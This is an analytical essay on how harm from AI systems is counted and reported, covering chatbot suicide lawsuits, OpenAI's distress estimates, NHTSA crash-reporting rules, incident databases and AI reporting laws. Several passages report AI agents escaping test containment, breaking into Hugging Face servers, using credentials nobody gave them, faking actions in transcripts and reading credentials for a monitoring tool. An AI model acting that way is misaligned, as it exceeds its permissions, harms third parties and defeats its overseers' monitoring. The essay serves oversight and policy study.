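In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. The Raine family and the Adams estate had opposed this, but the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) included their cases and paused all twelve until they had a trial judge. Coordination lets the lawyers gather evidence about ChatGPT's design once for all the cases, though they will still have to show how ChatGPT affected each person.

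The cases were still at an early stage in the summer. On 4 August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen lawsuits by then and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thinks the litigation could last for years.

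Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. This may be easier to prove than a wrongful death, because a state can try to show that a company misled its customers without first establishing why any one of them died.

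The cases also involve developers other than OpenAI. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had died by suicide the previous October, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Fortune (2026) mentions an earlier chatbot case that ended in a settlement, with no admission of liability in the filings. A settlement may be the best outcome for a family, but it does not establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

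The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm. It leaves out families who never found the conversations or did not want to sue, and it includes cases where a court may decide the chatbot played no part.

### What OpenAI's estimates count

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cited them alongside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. The numbers of people in the last column are calculated from the estimates and that figure.

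| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed descriptions of what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had clinicians review them, and used a detection system to estimate how often real conversations matched.

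Like a monitor that checks agents for misconduct, this system looks for something rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it produces some false positives. If it wrongly flagged one user in 5,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 160,000 of the 560,000 people in the table. The system also misses some real cases, and OpenAI does not publish the rate of either kind of error.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected in The New York Times the next day that the company had given no earlier figures for comparison. Later figures may not help much, because OpenAI warns that it may change its methods and that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

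Even perfect figures of this kind would measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. A large share of the people who call crisis lines are suicidal because suicidal people seek out that help. Lonely or frightened people may likewise turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. The measured share of users in distress could therefore rise because ChatGPT was making people worse, because more people in trouble were coming to it for help, or because the detection system had improved.

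The figures can also miss harm. Someone may stop taking medication on a chatbot's advice without writing anything that sounds like a crisis. A user who goes into hospital or dies drops out of the next week's count.

### Five more cases in a hundred

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them suffer some rare and serious outcome each year. Without the chatbot, we would expect 100 of its users to suffer it each year. If the chatbot raises the risk by 5%, the expected number becomes 105.

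Counts of rare, independent events vary from year to year by roughly the square root of the expected number, in this case √100 = 10. The five extra cases are only half that. Even if the chatbot did no harm, about one year in three would have 105 or more cases. In any one year, a health agency that investigated whenever the count reached 120 would have only about an 8% chance of noticing the real increase, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if there were no increase.

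None of the 105 cases would look different from the others. If investigators had a complete file on each person, they might find a few cases in which the chatbot clearly played a part, but for many they could say only that the risk had been slightly higher. A rule requiring companies to report car crashes is triggered by a definite event, but there is no such event here.

Chance would be less of a problem for a product with more users. With 800 million users and the same invented rates, the expected number of cases would be 80,000 and the chatbot would add 4,000. That increase is about 14 times the normal variation of 283, too large to be explained by chance.

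But to detect an excess of 4,000 cases, researchers would need to estimate how many would have occurred without the chatbot, and an estimate 5% too high would hide the entire effect. ChatGPT's users differ from other people in age, country, health and income, and rates of suicide and mental illness change for many reasons besides chatbots. For a very popular chatbot, the main difficulty is finding a fair comparison, and having more users doesn't solve it.

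### Separating cause from correlation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or one of two voice modes and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so the lonelier ones may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

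The trial was far too small to detect rare harm. At the hypothetical rate of 10 cases per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases among a thousand people over four weeks is 0.008.

In October 2025 work by OpenAI, clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses from its models to people in serious distress. They judged that the new GPT-5 model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, though they agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that the new model behaves better and that GPT-4o often responded badly to difficult conversations. It does not show how much users benefited.

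A developer could measure that by adapting the way it already releases updates, giving a new version to a random half of its users and keeping the other half on the old version for a year. It would need about 64 million users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in the hypothetical outcome, so very few organisations other than the largest AI companies could run the experiment. It would be wrong to keep giving people a version the company suspected was dangerous, so the experiment would suit ordinary updates that nobody expected to cause harm. The sycophantic GPT-4o reached all users within two days, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week. The quick withdrawal was good for users but left little data to study.

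Researchers could also compare each person with themselves, as they do when studying the side effects of vaccines. They would check whether hospital admissions for psychosis clustered in the weeks after a patient used a chatbot heavily or the model changed. This accounts for differences between people, such as family history, but a developing illness might lead someone to use the chatbot more. The dates of model updates would help with that problem, because users do not choose them.

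Any of these studies would require the developer to supply the dates on which each account used each version, how heavily the person used it, and preferably the conversations. Someone would then have to match the accounts with hospital or death records, which the developer does not have. In a lawsuit, a court can order the developer to disclose one person's data. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI only days to hand over an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who had sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A study would need records for thousands or millions of people, most of whom have never sued and may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Developers could reduce the privacy risk by letting approved researchers match the two sets of records on a secure system and take away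 only the totals.

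## Crash reports for automated cars

Unlike most harm from chatbots, a car crash happens at a clear moment, and it usually leaves a damaged car and a police report. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using a driver-assistance system. Three days later the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

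Finding out whether automation caused a crash can take much longer, because the driver, another car or the weather may also have contributed. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, avoids this problem by requiring companies to report a crash if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, describes the order as the only national reporting requirement of its kind (IIHS (2026)).

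### Which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of system. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), can steer and control the car's speed, but a person must watch the road at all times. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires crash reports from the manufacturers and operators it lists by name, including Ford, Honda and the chipmaker Nvidia, but not from drivers or independent dealers.

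| Deadline | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, or a vehicle has to be towed away |
| 15th of the next month | No report required | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, and some with less |

The five-day deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the information. A company that breaks the rules faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order is in effect until April 2028.

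Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control back to the driver one second before impact. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds. The order also counts a failed attempt to switch the automation on.

NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly data files, which give the company, model, month and usually a description of what happened. Earlier versions of the order required some reports within one day. The 2025 amendment also dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes just because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about under-reporting.

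### Reporting a crash without admitting fault

One morning in July 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Las Vegas was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit its rear corner from behind, struck a utility pole and rolled back into the robotaxi. Waymo reported the crash because people from the SUV had gone to hospital, according to its report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. By Waymo's description, the robotaxi did nothing wrong, but the crash still counts as a reportable automated-car crash.

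Some people in the industry think this is a mistake. Marsh, who runs a small company called Robo Shepherd, objects in *Standardized Definitions, Categories, and Metrics for ADS/ADAS Safety Reporting* (2026) that "crash" covers events manufacturers cannot influence, such as another car hitting a stationary one from behind. He argues that the resulting statistics confuse the public. They probably do, but if companies had to report only the crashes their systems caused, each company would decide which those were. NHTSA would never see the cases it might have judged differently, such as a robotaxi being hit from behind after braking for no reason.

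The order leaves the sorting to NHTSA's analysts, who can do it later by comparing many cases. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) describes a team that classified 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been in use. The team classified each crash by type and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand. The presentation makes no claim about safety.

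### An investigation that the reports started

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA wanted to know whether it could detect when glare, fog or dust was obscuring their view. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

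NHTSA then widened the investigation to 3.2 million cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The agency was still asking Tesla for information in July 2026.

Four reports were enough to start this because they described similar circumstances. A police officer at any one of the crashes might have blamed the sun or an inattentive driver. Only someone who could compare crashes from different places could see the pattern. The hospitals in Elmore's imagined example could not make that kind of comparison.

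The reports are only one source of leads, however. In a letter to Tesla about a separate investigation, into whether FSD broke traffic laws, NHTSA listed 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the order as possibly relevant. The order does not require anyone to report a near miss, such as a car running a red light without hitting anything.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

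*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. Its figures imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. It argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven, but notes that a larger share of FSD's miles are now in cities, where driving is harder, so some of the increase could come from where people use the system.

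Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). The order does not require companies to report mileage, so its data alone would show the rise in crashes but not the fall in the rate. For its investigation of FSD, NHTSA had to ask Tesla separately for monthly mileage in each driving mode (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

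Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers receive detailed data from their cars almost at once. Others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the automation was on. A company with better-connected cars can therefore look more dangerous because it learns of more crashes.

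An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a comparison.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with automation | 100 million | 20 million |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 100 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 40% |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 40 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A looks almost five times as dangerous as B by raw crash count. Dividing by miles makes them look about equal, but B's cars actually crash two and a half times as often as A's. Mileage figures would correct for fleet size, but they wouldn't reveal the crashes that B never heard about.

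Researchers can compare crash rates more fairly when they know how many miles a fleet has driven and its operator learns of nearly every crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the description of the crash. Outsiders would most want these details to judge what went wrong. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more deaths from the federal records, but redactions limited what they could learn about those deaths (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*,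 2026).

### What Cruise left out

Even an unredacted description can be incomplete, because the company writes it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

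The crash was in the news by the next day. Cruise told journalists that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, which was true, but didn't mention the dragging. It also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA under the order.

On 3 October, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies and played, or tried to play, a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging but that nobody mentioned it in those meetings. The staff had expected officials to see the dragging in the video, but a poor internet connection may have kept some of them from seeing the whole video.

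California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. The department obtained a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

In 2024, California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. That year Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars,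 and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition.

Within hours, it was clear that a driverless car had been involved in a crash and whose car it was. Cruise's disclosure failed only on the dragging, the one detail that revealed a fault in the software. Until that came out, the crash seemed to be entirely a human driver's fault. OpenAI also disclosed less in its first public account of the Medicare breach than it had told the victim. Officials could check Cruise's account because there was a video and the agencies talked to each other.

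### Tesla's late reports

A company can also report crashes too late. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

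NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a September letter to Tesla, lists about 120 suspect reports. One of them is also among the reports behind the visibility investigation. In the letter, NHTSA asks when Tesla first had notice of each crash, which computer failures had affected its reporting, and whether customers had told it about crashes that it never reported. Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to answer. NHTSA sent another letter in October, but does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a fine since then.

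Whether Tesla reported late depends largely on when it had notice of the crashes. If a car sent crash data to Tesla's servers and a fault kept anyone from seeing it for six months, Tesla could argue that the deadline had not started. The order's definition of notice seems to favour NHTSA, since it covers information received "from any internal or external source and in any form", including reports from vehicles. If 120 reports were each six weeks overdue, the daily fines would reach the $139 million maximum.

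Late reporting can also delay safety work. In the visibility investigation, Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day it began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that preparing the report led someone to look at the problem.

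### What would count as a crash for an agent or a chatbot?

A robotaxi's automation is on for nearly all of its working day, so constant use alone does not rule out a similar rule for other AI. The rule works for robotaxis because a crash happens to the vehicle and is over in seconds. Harm from a chatbot may come weeks after a conversation, and to someone who never used the chatbot, as with Suzanne Adams.

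A longer window would catch more of these harms, but also a great many coincidences. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, 80,000 of them would suffer a rare and serious outcome each year even if the chatbot were harmless. If a developer had to report every case in which the person had used the chatbot in the previous week, it would have to report nearly all 80,000, and the total would mostly reflect how many people used the chatbot.

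The developer would not hear about most of those cases. A more practical rule would borrow NHTSA's idea of notice and require a developer to file a report whenever a family, a court or a journalist told it that a recent user had died or gone to hospital. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to file a report when the Raine family sued, without accepting any blame. A regulator could then compare dates and model versions across cases years before the courts ruled on them. It would still not learn of cases where the family never found the conversations.

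For AI agents, some events are nearly as definite as an airbag going off. An agent might use a password that nobody gave it, reach the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, or run commands on a stranger's server. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all three, and the Medicare agent ran commands on a stranger's server. Claude's false police tip would not have counted as any of these events. Adding every form sent to a public authority would cover the tip, but it would also cover routine tasks such as renewing a parking permit.

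*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends systems for reporting harm from AI after its release. It describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary tools that should follow from a policy's purpose. A regulator who wants to study near misses might want a report of every escape from a test environment, but for one who wants to warn victims, an escape matters much less than contact with somebody else's computer.

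A crash that sets off an airbag is also easy to notice, whereas a developer may have to search billions of transcripts to find a stolen password. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would not have made OpenAI look for the Medicare breach any sooner. Regulators could instead require large developers to respond whenever an organisation announces a break-in, by checking whether their agents contacted its systems in the preceding week, even if they have no reason to suspect them. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to check its logs after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, three days before the alert that started its inquiry. Agents often download models from Hugging Face, so the search would have returned many harmless visits, and someone would have had to sort them as NHTSA's analysts sort crashes. The rule would not have helped Services Australia,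 which did not know about its break-in until OpenAI wrote to it.

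## Incident databases and reporting laws

Hardly any companies have to tell a government when their AI fails, except the makers of a few regulated products such as automated cars. The public record of AI failures therefore comes largely from journalists, and two databases collect their reports.

Anyone can report "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether to list it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the editors had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and listed 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most of them seem to send in what they happen to read, so the AIID partly reflects their reading habits.

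The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which instead uses a language model to sort news coverage. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and the model classifies the event as an incident if AI led to harm, or as a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm. AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and the total passed 17,000 by mid-September.

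Some of the hazards are real near misses, such as the case of an Argentine 15-year-old who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a school attack before police raided his home. Others are only opinions, such as an Australian bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin, both among AIM's hazards in September 2026.

AIM also lists some events many times. At least eight entries cover the Hugging Face intrusion, starting with OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). This is partly because the software groups articles within a four-day window, so an article published a week later can start a new entry. One entry combines the intrusion with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Another, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), states both that agents broke into Hugging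 Face and that no agents left OpenAI's network.

### When an event enters the record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) page *Government of Australia* lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707 and dates it 18 June 2026. The AIID numbers incidents in the order it adds them and had only reached 1618 by the end of July, so it added the breach later. Its editors could hardly have listed the breach before 24 September, when the Australian prime minister announced it. A researcher who counted June's incidents in August would have missed one of the most serious, with no sign in the data that anything was missing.

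When the database is sorted by date, the breach now appears in June, as though somebody had noticed it then. The most recent months in such a database usually look quieter than they were, and their counts are likely to grow for years. In the spring of 2026, for example, the AIID added a wrongful arrest from 2021.

The same page lists a consultancy's report to the Australian government that contained invented citations. The report and the Medicare breach each count as one incident.

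### Why a count can rise

The AIID has been growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incidents from August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) covered 108 from November to January. The numbering implies 109 from February to April, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 covered 148.

Part of that jump came from a search by one editor, Atherton, who looked through Kosovo's local news for earlier cases after reports of faked videos during an election there. At least 15 of the 148 incidents come from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

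More generally, three things can push a count up, and they multiply:

listed incidents = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × chance that a database lists an incident.

Suppose AI use doubles, the chance that a harmful incident is listed rises by half, and each use becomes a third less likely to cause harm. The number of listed incidents still doubles (2 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 2), even though AI has become safer.

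The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share corrects for growing interest in AI but doesn't show whether harm is rising. If newspapers print twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share of stories about incidents will fall even if just as many people get hurt.

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's developer Sean McGregor, propose a way to separate these causes. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, from whatever sources exist. The result falls into one of four groups:

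- Escalating: exposure is growing or steady, and each exposure does more harm.
- Mitigating: exposure is growing, but each exposure does no more harm than before.
- Concentrating: exposure is shrinking, but each exposure does at least as much harm.
- Receding: neither is getting worse.

If the evidence is too poor, the analyst is supposed to say so and leave the question unclassified.

Their main example is about Americans who turn to chatbots with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

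| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

AIM's raw count rose almost tenfold, but nearly all the entries were duplicates or general articles. The estimates suggest that harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating. Their model gives a probability of about 59% that the trend is mitigating and about 10% that it is escalating, and the remaining probability is inconclusive.

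The example demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about chatbots. Nearly everything in the last three rows comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. Mengesha and colleagues applied this estimate to both years and to every other company's chatbot, so exposure rose only because the number of users did. The rates of harmful responses come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so the rates in ordinary conversations may be much lower.

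The method failed for cyberattacks. Attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues couldn't estimate either trend well enough to classify the question.

### Estimating what both lists missed

A method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake could also estimate how many AI incidents the databases have missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed.

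Suppose one list has 40 incidents from a given year, a second has 30, and 6 are on both. The first list has therefore caught 6 of the second list's 30, or 20%. If it caught 20% of all incidents, and that came to 40, there must have been

40 × 30 / 6 = 200.

The lists together contain 64 different incidents (40 + 30 − 6), so the estimate implies that 136 are on neither.

The estimate is very rough because the overlap is so small. If the lists had shared 4 incidents, it would be 300, and if they had shared 8, it would be 150. The researcher also has to recognise when two entries describe the same event, which is not easy when one database has eight entries for it. Each missed match makes the estimate too high.

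More seriously, the method assumes the lists are independent, so that being on one makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same news reports. Suppose there were 200 incidents, but newspapers covered only 80 of them, and both lists were compiled only from newspapers. A list of 40 would contain half of those 80, so it should also contain about half of the 30 incidents on the other list, or 15. The estimate would then be 40 × 30 / 15 = 80, which is the number of incidents covered by newspapers and leaves out the other 120.

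When lists share sources, they overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Adding more lists that draw on the same sources doesn't fix this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify incidents from the AIID, so every incident on it is already in the AIID. If every incident on a list of 30 also appears on a list of 40, the formula gives a total of 40, as though no incidents were missing from the longer list.

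Researchers would need two lists based on different kinds of evidence. One could be OpenAI's list of the organisations it has notified about its agents. Researchers could build the other by asking a large sample of organisations whether they had independently noticed an intrusion by those agents. If OpenAI's list had 100 names, and 10 of the 20 organisations that had noticed an intrusion were on it, the estimated number of affected organisations would be 100 × 20 / 10 = 200, so OpenAI would have found about half. This estimate would probably be too low, because a noisy intrusion is easier for both OpenAI and the victim to notice.

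### Who must report what

A reporting law could put incidents on the record that no journalist has heard of. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the only jurisdictions with laws specifically on reporting AI incidents were the European Union, California and New York. (They leave out rules for single products, such as the American order on automated cars.)

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
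|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems and, in some cases, those that use them | National authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 in the original act |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
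| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | New York State | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for many high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, which would leave Article 73 with little to apply to until then. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but a 2026 amendment changed what developers must report. The earlier version concerned harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the amended act uses California's definition instead.

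Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents. Fortune (2026) gives the law's deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. Those figures match the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Both EU articles cover "serious incidents". An incident is serious if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to someone's death or serious harm to their health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. California's "critical safety incidents" are narrower:

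- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the files that make up the model) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests of this very behaviour don't count.

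Only the last of these can apply before anyone has come to harm, as Gomez and colleagues point out.

### Four cases under these laws

The table below assumes that all these laws were in force and applied where each case happened. It omits Article 73, which probably wouldn't have covered any of the four cases. That article applies to "high-risk" AI, which means particular uses such as choosing job applicants, not agents in a laboratory or ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

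| Case | Had the developer released the model? | Was there confirmed harm? | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Mostly not | Theft of data, but no injuries | Doubtful | Only as deception |
| Medicare breach | No | Very little | No | No |
| False police tip | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot-related death | Yes | A death, with a disputed cause | Possibly | Almost certainly not |

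The European duties in Article 55 may not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. They begin when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A regulator could argue that the duties applied to the few agents that ran on the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but would then have to show that the harm was serious. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, which may not count as "serious harm to property".

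OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about its agents' use of the German wiki, although the harm there was much smaller. The company may read the article more broadly, or it may have wanted to be careful.

California's SB 53 can apply to an unreleased model, because its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't mention release. Nobody was hurt, so only the definition's deception clause could apply here. Some of the agents faked actions in their transcripts, and others read the credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Whether this behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and the developer judges first.

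The Medicare breach meets neither condition, because OpenAI had not released the model and the agent did little damage. If California's 15-day deadline had applied anyway, counted from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But these laws require companies to report to regulators, so the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, which would still have needed to pass it on to the agency with the vulnerable website.

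The model in the police tip case had been on the market for nine months, so it met Article 55's condition about release. The reporting duty still doesn't apply, because no harm followed. Even if detectives had wasted a day on the false lead, the harm would have been far below every threshold. The AIID could list the tip, because its definition of an incident includes near harm.

Even a death linked to a commercial chatbot may fall outside the reporting laws. In 2026, the AIID added the July 2025 suicide of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal. Its entry alleges that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations with ChatGPT that preceded her death. The database accepts allegations, but Article 55 covers a death only if the model led to it, at least indirectly, and a developer that denies this in court is unlikely to concede it in a report to a regulator. SB 53 would require a catastrophe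 or a loss of control, and a chatbot giving one person terrible advice is probably neither.

A thousand such deaths might not change the result in California because, as Gomez and colleagues note, SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related incidents. In the EU, each death could count as a serious incident, but someone would still have to establish the chatbot's part in it.

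### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues argue that some events are so dangerous that they should be reported before harm is confirmed. They draw on the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. They see a similar need for early reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm, as when an AI model gives someone help with a biological weapon.

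An eight-step procedure for escalating AI incidents internationally has an immediate trigger for three events: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model. In a trial on ten cases, the procedure escalated five, raised a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Ten cases are too few to show how often it would be wrong, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

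A reporting law with the same trigger might have applied to OpenAI from late May 2026, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether it applied would depend on the meaning of "loss of control". OpenAI's staff could still stop the test runs at any time, and a company lawyer would surely have argued that they had therefore not lost control. A more definite trigger, such as an agent reaching the internet from an offline test, would leave less to argue about.

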